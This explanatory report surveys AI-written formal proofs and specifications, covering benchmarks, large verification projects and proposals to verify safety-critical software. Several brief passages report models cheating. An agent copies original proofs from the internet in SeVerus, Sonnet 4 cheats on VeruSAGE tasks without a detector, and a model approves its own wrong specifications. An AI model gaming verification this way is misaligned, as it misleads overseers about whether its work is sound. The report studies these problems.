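Even with a perfect specification, a proof doesn't cover all the software and hardware a program depends on. Dafny proves a property of Dafny code, but the computer runs the Python or C# that Dafny's compiler produces, together with libraries that may be unverified. A bug in the compiler or a library, or a hardware fault, can make the running program behave differently from the one in the proof. A bug in the verifier could also make it accept an invalid proof, though Lean's kernel reduces that risk.

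The program in the proof may also differ from the original. In *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026), an agent translates a Python program into Lean, then states and proves theorems about the Lean version. These proofs do not certify the Python program. The team ran the Python tests on its own reference translations, which makes a mismatch less likely but does not rule it out. The Rust-to-Lean translation in AEGIS has a similar check.

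Numbers are a common source of mismatch between a proof and the program that runs. Lean's kernel doesn't support reasoning about the language's built-in floating-point type, so an author may prove a theorem about real numbers instead. That theorem can be true of the reals but false of the program. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 in real arithmetic but not in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. VeriBench therefore requires its reference files to declare which kind of number each theorem is about.

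### Testing a specification on examples

The easiest remedy is to test the specification on concrete cases. It should accept valid inputs with correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. For `Sort`, the original postcondition wrongly accepts an empty result for the input 3, 7, 5, which reveals the gap.

Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe that turns Verus postconditions into Rust programs and runs them on wrong outputs. It found 60 incomplete postconditions while they were assembling VeriContest. One was for the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8.

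This method is only as good as its examples. The original VERINA tests had on average about six right outputs and 13 wrong ones per problem, and fewer than one invalid input. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, expanded them to 370, 1,114 and 119, at a cost of $59 in model calls. They call the result VerinaPlus. Their wrong outputs are hard to reject because they come from programs designed to exploit flawed specifications:

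1. Language models write specifications for each problem.
2. A more capable model writes a program that meets one of these specifications without solving the problem.
3. The team runs that program and keeps its output if it differs from the reference program's output and the flawed specification accepts it.

With one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications fell from 68.8% on the old tests to 44.4% on the new ones. Its score for writing code fell from 96.8% to 86.2%. That is 46 fewer correct specifications and 20 fewer correct programs out of 189.

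Some of the drop could come from the tests. If a problem has several right answers, a good specification could lose credit for accepting a correct output that differs from the reference program's. VERINA contains a few awkward cases, such as the theorem that Aristotle refuted because of ties. Bai and colleagues also produced VerinaLite, which is smaller than their full expanded set but about 14 times the size of the original. Models scored about the same on it as on the full set.

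Wang and colleagues tested how much a set of examples can catch. They took specifications they had proved equivalent to the reference, altered one condition in each, and checked whether the examples revealed the change:

| Change to the specification | Altered versions | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition too loose | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition too loose | 415 | 334 |
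| Postcondition stricter than the reference | 72 | 0 |

Loose conditions went undetected when the examples had no case that only the missing condition would reject. In one task, deleting the requirement that *N* be positive went unnoticed because every invalid input also broke another rule. Extra-strict postconditions went undetected because the program's outputs still met them. Such a postcondition may be harmless, but it may also rule out other equally good programs.

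### Proving two specifications equivalent

Examples can show that a specification is wrong, but a finite set of them can rarely show that it is right. If a trusted reference exists, a verifier can compare the two for all inputs. Let *P* and *Q* be the new precondition and postcondition, and *P*₀ and *Q*₀ those of the reference. Wang and colleagues ask Verus to prove four implications:

```
P0 ⇒ P     the new precondition allows every input the reference allows
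Q  ⇒ Q0    the new postcondition is at least as strict
P  ⇒ P0    the new precondition allows no extra inputs
Q0 ⇒ Q     the new postcondition is no stricter
```

If the first two hold, any program that meets the new specification also meets the reference. If all four hold, the specifications are equivalent. For `Sort`, let *Q* be the original postcondition and *Q*₀ the complete one. Then *Q*₀ implies *Q*, but *Q* does not imply *Q*₀, because returning the empty list for a nonempty input satisfies only *Q*.

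Of the accepted files that passed every available example, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to their references. The rest are a mix of real differences and cases where the solver found no proof.

A difference may also come from a defect in the reference. Among the files that failed the comparison, 42.5% had a specification that Verus proved to be at least as strong as the reference. In one task, the program returns the smallest element of an array, but the reference did not require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications, from five models, included that requirement. Wang and colleagues added it to the reference, and ten of the 11 were then proved equivalent to it. They also reviewed 61 references that looked suspicious and found probable defects in 36. Because they reviewed only suspicious ones, the defect rate among all 762 references is unknown.

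Outside benchmarks, there is usually no reference to check a specification against. A verifier can instead try to prove that the specification allows exactly the outputs that the program returns. This check would catch `Sort`, whose postcondition allows many lists besides the empty one. But it would accept the same program if the specification required an empty result. It would also reject sensible specifications that leave some freedom, such as one for a search that may return any matching position.

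### Consistency checks and human review

Clover, which Chuyue Sun and colleagues proposed in 2023, checks whether code, its English description and its formal annotations agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, and the method needs no reference. But it cannot catch a misunderstanding that all three share, which is a real possibility if the same model wrote them.

Checking that a formal specification matches its English description usually requires a language model, which can make mistakes. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications and approved 49 of 191 wrong ones, although each failed on a known test case. Another option is to translate the specification back into plain English and ask the user whether it is what they meant.

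Human review remains necessary, but it also misses errors. People wrote CLEVER's references, and half were wrong. For VeriBench, a language model drafted the reference files and a second person reviewed them, but on average only about 57% of the theorems in a reference file have complete proofs. Wang and colleagues had two independent judges assess the 61 suspicious references. The judges agreed on 57, and an expert reviewed every label and settled the other four.

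Attempting a proof exposes some specification errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that such errors make up a substantial share of the problems industrial teams find this way, and that the seL4 developers needed many rounds to match the formal specification to the behaviour they intended. The paper uses automatic checks for vacuity and counterexamples, but finds that detecting many defects still requires understanding what the statement means.

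### Whether general models write better specifications

VeriBench offers a rare direct comparison between general models and a specialised one. It has 884 tasks, including 460 based on a computer security course at MIT and 282 from fields such as medicine, aerospace and finance. The main results cover 176 reference files from a smaller core. Each agent had up to an hour per task. A score from 0 to 1 estimates how closely the agent's theorems match the reference theorems:

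| System | Files that Lean accepts | Own theorems with complete proofs | Match with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23.7% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11.4% | 0.098 |
| One call to Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% | 28.2% | 0.105 |
| Leanstral v2, specialised in Lean | 29.2% | 6.5% | 0.058 |

The general models had higher match scores than Leanstral, but all the scores are poor. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.156, on a different set of tasks. Leanstral's files failed Lean's checks about as often as those from the single call, so invalid files alone do not explain its lower score.

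The match scores are rough estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned them, and it may favour theorems by its own model family. A separate judge based on GPT-5.3-Codex agreed only moderately with five human raters (a correlation of 0.61, or about 0.38 for rankings). An agent can also lose points for stating true and useful theorems that differ from the reference.

Lean's feedback did not help with this part of the task. A single call to Sonnet 4.6 without tools matched the reference as well as Claude Code did with the same model. Lean's errors show whether a theorem is well formed and whether its proof works, but not whether it is the theorem the user needs.

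Wang and colleagues found a similar separation in Verus. With the same model, Qwen-Coder, one system got 20.6 percentage points more tasks past the verifier than another, but the two scored within half a point of each other on specification correctness. DeepSeek-Reasoner beat Llama by 24 points on verifier acceptance but had no clear lead on specification correctness. Skill at getting proofs accepted therefore seems to carry over poorly to writing correct specifications, at least among these older general models.

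There is little reason to expect training on proofs to produce good specifications. Most specialised provers, including Goedel-Code-Prover, start from a finished theorem, so there are few scores for writing specifications. Writing one also requires understanding a request in English, which general models should do better.

General models have improved at writing specifications, though less than at writing proofs. In the original VERINA evaluation by Ye and colleagues, o3 wrote correct specifications for 52.3% of the problems, and GPT-5.5 reached 68.8% on the same tests in May 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best proof scores of general models on VERINA rose from under 5% to EasyProver's 100%. The specification scores come from single attempts, while EasyProver could keep trying until Lean accepted a proof. A model that writes specifications has no similar check unless someone supplies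 examples or a reference.

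## From single functions to whole software systems

Most of the programs used to produce the scores so far are short and self-contained. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* notes that DafnyBench tests repairs within a single program, not proofs that draw on a whole code base. Real systems contain hundreds or thousands of functions that call one another, and their proofs depend on one another too.

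### What changes when functions depend on each other

Dafny and Verus check each function using only the contracts of the functions it calls, so those contracts must state everything the caller's proof needs from them. The earlier Verus function `total` adds up a list of small numbers and requires the sum to be at most 255. Suppose another module supplies the list, with at most 25 readings of at most 10 each. The sum cannot exceed 250, so the call is safe. But Verus can prove this only if the supplying function's postcondition states both limits and someone has proved a lemma that turns them into a limit on the sum. If the postcondition omits the limits, the caller's proof fails even if the postcondition is true.

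If a programmer raises the number of readings to 30, the unchanged code of `total` still verifies, but the sum can now reach 300, so Verus rejects the call. In a large system, an edit can break proofs in files that the programmer never opened.

Proofs about a software system also rely on definitions and lemmas specific to its project. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted these for 500 theorems from 23 Lean repositories, which cover compilers, programming languages, protocols and similar subjects. On average, a theorem and its proof referred directly to about 12 of them, and to about 38 when indirect dependencies were included. The average for VERINA was three.

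Shared state adds another difficulty. In an operating system or a group of servers, several components change the same data, so a fact that one component has established may be false a moment later. Developers usually handle this by finding an invariant of the whole system that every possible step of every component must preserve. As with loops, they often have to strengthen a true invariant before the verifier can prove it.

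### Contracts for two to five functions

*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write contracts that fit together. Its benchmark, DafnyCOMP, has 300 Dafny programs, each with two to five functions that pass data to one another without circular calls. The model must write specifications that establish correctness across the function boundaries.

*Local Success Does Not Compose* tested 13 models, and its project website gives headline rates of 99% for correct syntax and 7% for verification. A missing postcondition or a missing proof step can make verification fail, so the 7% reflects skill at writing both specifications and proofs. The benchmark dates from September 2025, and general models have become much better at proofs since then, so the figure is probably out of date. Still, the benchmark's programs are tiny compared with real software, and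 models could already verify most single-function Dafny tasks at the time.

### Proofs from real Rust systems

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof-only tasks from eight Rust projects that people had verified with Verus. The projects include operating system code, a memory allocator, storage software, and Anvil, which verifies controllers for Kubernetes (software that manages clusters of machines). Each task is a single file containing one function without its proof and everything that function depends on. Tasks average 498 lines of specification, compared with eight for the 150 small functions used to test AutoVerus.

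AutoVerus, which had proved 91% of those small functions, proved only 20% of the new tasks, even though it now ran on a newer model, o4-mini.

Yang and colleagues then ran six models in a general coding agent with a short prompt, and five of them also in an agent they had built for Verus. Each model had one run per task:

| Model | General coding agent | Cost per task | Agent built for Verus | Cost per task |
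|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | $0.81 | 41% | $0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 (open weights) | 25% | about $0.70 | 45% | not given |
| GPT-5 | 50% | $1.30 | 56% | $0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | $6.65 | 58% | $1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $5.61 | 67% | $1.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | $13.65 | not run | |

Memorisation does not seem to explain the high scores. One of the projects, the operating system Atmosphere, was not yet public when Yang and colleagues began their experiments, and Opus 4.5 proved 93% of its tasks.

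The 94% depends on help from the original human proofs. In 460 of the tasks, the human proof used helper lemmas, and the task file still contains their statements. When Yang and colleagues removed them, Opus 4.5's score on these tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and its average cost rose to $52 per task. The drop was much larger for Anvil's controllers, where a task has about 2,000 lines of specification. Opus 4.5 proved 83% of the controller tasks with the lemmas and 41% without them, where the cost was $96 per task. It spent more than $500 on one controller task and failed. The people who wrote these proofs often strengthened an invariant until every step preserved it, and Yang and colleagues found that the models struggled to do the same.

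In the single-file format, the model also doesn't have to search the project. In a small trial, Sonnet 4.5 worked on two Atmosphere functions inside the full repository of more than 150 files. It proved one at 1.8 times the single-file cost. On the other, it used up its token allowance after an hour and more than $40, although it had proved that function in the single-file format.

Concurrency remains mostly untested. The benchmark leaves out the Verus features for concurrent code and unsafe data types, so the 94% is weak evidence about systems in which many threads share memory.

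### Rebuilding a proof without the original lemmas

*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) studied the missing lemmas in more detail and kept the agent inside the full project. One example is a short function that checks whether a list is in ascending order and contains no value more than twice. Its reference proof uses 17 helper lemmas, some of which depend on others.

Each top-level function or theorem in a project is a target with its own series of tasks, called levels. At the first level, the agent has to prove a single lemma. At each later level, more of the original proof is missing, and at the last level the agent must prove the target with no helper lemmas. Six Verus projects produced 819 targets and 10,095 levels.

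GPT-6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, attempted a sample of 60 targets in late 2026, with a limit of $5 and four hours per attempt. It reached the last level of 52 targets, including every target with fewer than 50 levels, but it reliably solved only 35% of all levels in the sample.

The two figures differ so much because the second gives long proofs more weight. One Anvil theorem has 894 levels, about a third of the sample's 2,784. It states that four controllers sharing a cluster are safe and eventually bring it to a stable state, and its original proof uses 655 lemmas. Sol reliably reached level 23. For an engineer who wants helper functions proved, 52 out of 60 is the more useful number. But the usual reason to verify a system is to prove a theorem about the whole of it, and the agents made almost no progress on that kind of theorem.

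The $5 limit accounts for some of the failures, since nearly all of Sol's failed attempts reached it. But the cheaper GPT-6 Luna also scored 35%, at about a fifth of the total cost, and never reached the limit in the experiment on the longest targets. So a larger budget alone would probably not have been enough, at least for Luna.

Public repositories also make cheating easy. In a preliminary run with internet access, Sol downloaded the original project in 11 attempts and copied its proofs. Silva and colleagues discarded that run and blocked network access. In the main runs, Sol's successful proofs restated only 11% of the deleted lemmas on average, which suggests that it mostly devised its own proofs. The exception was Vest, a project for parsing binary data, where it restated about three quarters.

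### Theorems from Lean repositories

Xin and colleagues tested models on the 500 Lean theorems, again as a proof-only task. General models could write eight proofs per theorem and revise each up to three times using Lean's error messages. In one condition, the prompt contained only the definitions and lemmas that the original proof needed, which a person or a search tool would normally have to find. In the other, it contained the whole repository, or as much of it as the model could accept.

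| Model | Only the relevant definitions and lemmas | Whole repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (specialised) | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Finding the right lemmas was only part of the problem, because the best model failed on 59% of the theorems even when given them. Theorems at the end of long chains of definitions were the hardest. On the two largest repositories, Gemini 3 Pro solved 17.6% of theorems when given the relevant lemmas and 10.9% when given the repository. On the other 21, it solved 47.6% and 43.7%. Xin and colleagues had excluded theorems that Lean's standard automation could prove, so the set is harder than a random sample from these projects.

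Opus 4.5 scored 94% on the Rust tasks and 31% on the Lean tasks, but the tests differ in more than the language. On the Rust tasks, it could run Verus and search its standard library without limit, and Z3 filled in many of the proof steps. In Lean, it had to submit whole proofs and could correct each one up to three times.

In May 2026, Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph scored 94% on VeriSoftBench, ahead of Aristotle at 69% and Gemini 3 Pro at 65%. The two lower figures match Xin and colleagues' results, but they come from a separate set of 100 tasks that is much easier than the full benchmark. Xin and colleagues prepared this set because Aristotle needs a project that compiles with one particular version of Mathlib. In this set, the prover can also see the statements of all the lemmas that come before the theorem in its file. Without these statements, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from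 65% to 41%.

Xin and colleagues did not test Aleph. Logical Intelligence attributes Aleph's 94% to the benchmark's official leaderboard and gives no budget or number of attempts. If the figure is right, Aleph was far ahead of Aristotle on this set, but the figure is not comparable with the 41% that Gemini 3 Pro reached on the full 500 tasks.

### General models, special training and harnesses at this scale

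On the Rust systems, the choice of model affected scores more than the choice of agent. In the same general coding agent, scores ranged from 17% to 94% depending on the model. Moving a model from one agent to the other changed its score by at most 24 percentage points.

The agent built for Verus added about 15,600 lines of Python to AutoVerus. Its planner chooses among more than 16 specialised prompts, such as those for induction or arithmetic on bit patterns. The agent more than doubled o4-mini's score, partly because it can repair many of that model's frequent syntax errors, but it lowered the scores of both Sonnet models. For one memory allocator function, Sonnet 4.5 needed ten of the agent's small steps to find the proof and ran past the 20-minute limit. In the general agent, it rewrote the whole proof and finished in two and a half minutes. Only the specialised agent had a time limit,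 so some of the loss may come from the limit rather than the design.

Strong models still needed simpler tools. Sonnet 4.5 got the proof right on the first try for only 3% of tasks, and otherwise had to run Verus repeatedly. Access to Verus's standard library and to a program that detects cheating let GPT-5 prove 26% more tasks and Sonnet 4.5 prove 9% more. Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks without the cheating detector, while every model cheated on less than 1.5% with it.

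Specialised provers have a weaker record on whole projects, at least in public tests. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved about one in twenty VeriSoftBench theorems, although Xin and colleagues could not tell whether its mathematical training, the long chains of definitions or the limit of eight attempts caused this. Aristotle beat Gemini 3 Pro by four points on the easier set, but it also had its own search procedure and a compiled project to work in. Aleph may be the exception, but Logical Intelligence has not published the tests that would separate the effect of its fine-tuning from the effects of its harness and the models it calls. Special training might also make proofs cheaper. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) has this aim and uses tasks from six of the VeruSAGE-Bench projects for its evaluation.

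### Large proofs that agents have written

Benchmarks start from proofs people have already finished, but a few projects show what agents can produce when no finished proof exists in the same language.

The 37 Dafny algorithms that Wesselink and colleagues verified with Claude come to 74,539 lines of code and proof, with more than 2,300 lemmas. Dafny checks all of it in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. These are some of the algorithms, with the calendar days from the first version of the pseudocode to the first complete verification:

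| Algorithm | Lines | Lemmas | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 456 | 11 | 1 |
| Edmonds' blossom algorithm (matching in graphs) | 3,285 | 82 | 1 |
| Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test | 9,731 | 370 | 14 |
| Biconnected components | 6,039 | 134 | 123 |

Nineteen of the 37 took a single day. The long times include weeks without progress, until the team added tools that measure which parts of a proof take the solver the most work. Wesselink and colleagues do not report the cost of the model calls or the hours people spent, and they did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone.

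The human supervisors intervened less as the work went on. For the blossom algorithm, they only chose the problem and watched, although the agent could consult an existing proof in Isabelle.

Keeping irrelevant facts away from Z3 was often harder than the mathematics. This matters more as methods grow, so a benchmark of small functions would hardly test it. In the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the points that every route through a graph must pass, the main method still had 36 timeouts after the agent had hidden some of the definitions from the solver. When the agent hid all of them and proved each needed fact in a separate lemma, the timeouts disappeared and the solver's work fell from about 2.1 billion resource units to 144 million.

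The proof of a related algorithm, which finds a graph's triconnected components, was still incomplete at 16,658 lines and 460 lemmas. The proof of Quickhull, a geometry algorithm, assumes that the input points have no awkward alignments. All the algorithms are well known, so they probably appeared in the models' training data. Each is also a stand-alone program, so the collection is better evidence about long, difficult proofs than about combining modules into one system.

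TLA-RS, one of the six Verus projects in SeVerus, is larger, with about 94,600 lines of Rust and 1,447 proof functions. It includes a safety proof for Raft, a protocol that lets a group of servers agree on the same sequence of operations. Silva and colleagues report that Claude Code is the project's main contributor, judging by its record of changes. That record does not show what the work cost or how much of the design and specification came from people.

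Yang and colleagues report a smaller case in which Sonnet 4.5 worked on proofs that Atmosphere's developers had not finished. One file had ten unproved lemmas, and the model completed it in 12 minutes for $11. Five of the lemmas needed corrections to their statements, which the human experts confirmed. One of the original statements was that the first element of a list never appears later in the list, which is false for the list 1, 1.

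The model also finished 23 of 25 incomplete functions, at an average of 13.5 minutes and $8.45 each. For 17 of the functions, the developers had already written much of the proof. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of these when it could see the human draft, but only six from scratch. The drafts gave it the outline of the argument, which the benchmarks without lemmas also leave out.

### Keeping old proofs working

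Someone has to maintain a system's proof, updating it when the program changes, as with seL4, and repairing it when the program stays the same but a verifier upgrade breaks the proof.

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, May 2026) describes an agent repairing a proof after such an upgrade. Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a version of the Ada language with formal contracts. Seven years earlier, he had proved some memory-copying routines correct. The code had not changed, but the proof failed with the latest prover, and he expected the repair to take several days. He gave a coding agent the code, the tools and his original blog post. After a few hints about strategy, it repaired the proof in about an hour. At his request, it then reduced the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120.

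Ochem has a commercial interest in the result, describes only one case, and does not name the model. The conditions were also favourable, because he knew the program was correct and the file already contained the specification and many of the intermediate assertions. The seL4 change was harder because the program's behaviour changed, so the developers also had to revise specifications and invariants. None of the benchmarks above tests changes to a program's behaviour, since they all delete proofs from a finished project.

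Agent-written proofs may also be harder to maintain. In the tasks it solved, Sonnet 4.5 added a median of 24 lines where people had added nine, partly because it failed to predict which facts Verus could prove unaided. One of its proofs contained 16 unnecessary lines. GPT-6 Sol's proofs in SeVerus had more assertions than the human ones and repeated more code. Wesselink and colleagues also say that a proof that passes verification may not be readable. Readability matters less if an agent can write a new proof after each change, but then every change adds the cost of a new proof. Re-proving 100 functions at Opus 4.5's average on VeruSAGE-Bench would cost about $1,400. GPT-6 Luna's attempts in SeVerus averaged about 35 cents, so the same job might now cost far less, as long as none of the functions needs the kind of long proof on which Luna failed.

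## Proposals to verify safety-critical and AI-written software

Several groups want to use AI-written proofs to verify software that people depend on, including the growing share that AI writes. They disagree about what to verify first and how much work to leave to people. Nearly all now expect general models to write most of the proofs.

### Tegmark's plan and the Signal project

In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that companies should use their most powerful neural networks to discover algorithms and write them as programs with proofs, then deploy only the programs and not the networks. He compares a network to a scientist who works out how to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask for the scientist's code and verify it rather than put the scientist at the controls.

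A person would write only the specification, and an AI would write the program and its proof. A small checker, which Tegmark estimates at about 300 lines of Python, would accept or reject them.

The plan depends on his conjecture that networks can turn more of their knowledge into code as they become more intelligent. He supports it by comparing cats, which can't write code, with people, who can write down a modest part of what they know. But much of what networks do well, such as recognising a face, has no known short program or formal specification, so the conjecture may fail for some of the abilities that make networks useful.

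The Beneficial AI Foundation, with which Tegmark works, is trying the approach on the messaging app Signal. Tegmark (2026) described the project's stages in April in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*. Researchers prove that Signal's protocols are secure as abstract designs. Separately, they translate its Rust code into Lean with Aeneas, which AEGIS also uses, and prove individual functions correct. A later stage would join the two. Humans write the specifications, and coding agents can write the proofs. Lean checks that the proofs are correct, and people check them for readability and speed.

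In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had done much of this work. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that agents in a system called AlphaProof Code proved Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), this took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification. To test the system, the team put two old bugs back into an isolated copy of the code, and AlphaProof Code proved both versions insecure.

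The proof covers the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't make the running code differ from the code that was proved, as it could in Dafny. The DeepMind announcement puts the proof at over three million lines of Lean, while Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines for the protocol's mathematics and another 5.3 million connecting it to the machine code. Agents picked out about 1% of the code base for people to review.

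### Guaranteed Safe AI and the public programmes

The Guaranteed Safe AI agenda, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, covers physical systems as well as software. An AI system would have to supply a proof with each output, showing that the risk of harm stays below an agreed limit in an agreed mathematical model of the environment. A "gatekeeper" would block any output without such a proof.

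Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 and runs to the end of 2027. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine learning, but cancelled the competition for this funding in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities "by default".

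His successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that ARIA had moved the money to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking formal models. She also thought international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

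ARIA wants a common mathematical framework that can represent ordinary programs, differential equations and random processes together, rather than a single existing language. People and AI would write the specifications jointly, and people would audit them.

Both ARIA documents cite the HACMS programme as a precedent. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it about a decade ago. Testers attacked real systems, including a crewed helicopter, that ran verified components such as seL4, and the components withstood the attacks. People wrote the proofs for those components. Ammann points out that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this.

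### De Moura's case for Lean

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, argues that AI already writes software faster than people can review it. He cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents built in two weeks for under $20,000, without proving it correct. He wants developers to verify existing software first and then rebuild the most important parts in Lean, including cryptography, core libraries, the database engine SQLite, compilers, and software that reads web and security data. Engineers would write the specifications with help from AI, and the proofs would be public.

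His main evidence is an experiment by Kim Morrison at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Claude, with no special training and little human guidance, converted the compression library zlib to Lean. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, at every compression level, for inputs under one gibibyte. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, but they would fail the library's existing tests, which the Lean version passed.

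De Moura, who has an interest in the conclusion, concludes that AI ability is no longer the barrier and that progress now depends on how good the verification platform is. He also argues that solvers that only accept or reject a proof give a model nothing to learn from. The 2025 results of Bursuc and colleagues count against this, since their models did much better in Dafny, which relies on such a solver, than in Lean. Dafny's own documentation better supports his other complaint, that solver-based proofs break after small changes.

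### Start-ups and their funding

Investors have put far more money into verification companies than ARIA put into the competition it cancelled:

- **Harmonic** began with mathematics. Soni, in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, reports that since October 2026 its prover Aristotle can also verify C programs and chip designs written in Verilog. Harmonic's total funding is $295 million, according to Inc. Russia.
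- **Axiom** raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, as The Indian Express reported. It uses Lean and wants to check code that AI systems generate.
- **&Truth**, which the Stanford professor Clark Barrett co-founded, raised $70 million in October 2026. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports that it intends to check code in many languages, builds on Lean, and plans to release its basic libraries as open source.
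- **Logical Intelligence** offers Aleph. Logical Intelligence says that customers already use it on ArkLib, a set of cryptographic libraries from the Ethereum Foundation.
- **Pramaana Labs** raised $27 million to check answers about tax, medicine and finance against formal versions of the rules. Experts in each field help to write these, Pramaana Labs (2026) says, including a former head of the US tax authority.

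Smaller companies include Midas, which raised $10 million according to BetaNews' *Midas wants AI systems to prove that confident-sounding responses are actually right*, and Sequent, which raised $2.2 million according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*. Together with the larger companies' rounds, these total about $600 million. Most of the companies' customers will have to supply or approve the specifications. Cade Metz of *The New York Times* writes that &Truth's system can write proofs only after someone has stated how an application should behave.

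The sums show that investors expect a market, but they are little evidence of whether special training works, because companies can also spend the money on harnesses, libraries and staff. Aleph, for example, began as a harness around general models.

### When verified coding arrives

If general models write the best proofs, AI is unlikely to make verification easy before it makes coding easy, and the evidence so far suggests that easy verification comes somewhat later. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 could write working Rust for nearly all of VeriContest's problems but could prove only about one in seven correct in a single attempt. Developers were shipping AI-written code without proofs throughout that period.

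The unverified version also came first for compilers. Anthropic's agents had built their unverified compiler by February 2026. In November, *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reported that parallel coding agents had ported CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. The agents had an existing proof to follow, so the port is weaker evidence that agents could verify a compiler of their own design.

This order complicates Tegmark's plan, because the networks that write the best proofs are the powerful ones he would keep out of direct use, and companies already sell them as general products. Verification could still make their output safer, but keeping the networks off the market would require laws or agreements. ARIA now considers international agreement on its own version of such a rule less likely.

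Relying on general coding models also affects how far people can trust the process. A checker can safely accept a proof from an untrusted model, but no checker will catch a misleading choice if the same model helps write the specification. Ammann lists this among ARIA's open questions, since the benefit of AI help depends on how reliable and well-aligned the models are.

### Cost and the race with attackers

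General models also make verification cheaper. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that verifying Rust code from scratch costs a few dollars per line on average, with wide variation. The seL4 team used an industry rule that put the cost of high-grade certification at about $1,000 per line.

Inc. Russia reports that Chuyue Sun, one of the researchers behind Clover, and her colleagues built a tool that completed a Signal verification task in half a day for under $500, while a similar task had previously taken three people five months. Sun has since joined &Truth.

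Large systems would still be expensive to verify. De Moura mentions that Amazon used AI to modernise 40 million lines of COBOL for Toyota. If the $3-a-line price for cryptographic Rust applied to business software, proofs for that much code would cost $120 million, even with the specifications already written.

Attackers benefit from the same models. Researchers recently used Aristotle to find critical bugs in PHP, a language that many websites run on, and Soni reports that this set off a global rush to install patches. An attacker needs only one flaw and no specification, while a defender needs a specification, a proof or a patch, and users who install the new version. Verification has one lasting advantage, which is that a correct proof rules out every flaw of the kind it covers, including those a future model might have found, but this only helps software verified before the attack.

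People who want defence to come first therefore can't easily make models good at writing proofs much earlier than models become good at coding in general, but they can prepare in advance what a capable model will need.

### What people can still advance separately

**Verifiers and libraries.** The clearest measurement of their effect comes from VeruSAGE-Bench, where better tools let GPT-5 prove 26% more tasks. In the cryptographic project, agents that initially ran on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 125,000 lines of proof for some 5,100 theorems. Lean's automation, written instructions and strict prompts helped keep the proofs manageable, and only 14 exceeded 500 lines. The project had no comparison run without the automation, so how much the automation contributed is unknown.

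Verifiers also need checking, especially once agents produce millions of lines of code that nobody reads. Lean FRO (2026) hosts several independent versions of Lean's kernel. If one accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of the two has a bug. De Moura argues that the company selling the AI should not also supply the verifier, because it would have a conflict of interest. The Lean FRO is a non-profit, although de Moura works for Amazon Web Services, whose engineers use Lean and helped to build EasyProver.

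ARIA's toolkit has a more speculative aim. Ammann wants it to store programs and proofs as structured data instead of text files, so that many agents can work in parallel and record failed approaches. ARIA has not yet shown that agents prove more this way.

**Specifications for widely used components.** The best evidence for this proposal is DeepMind's verification of part of the Signal protocol. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*, the Signal Foundation's earlier verification of parts of the code sped up the analysis, and DeepMind is publishing its own specification for others to use.

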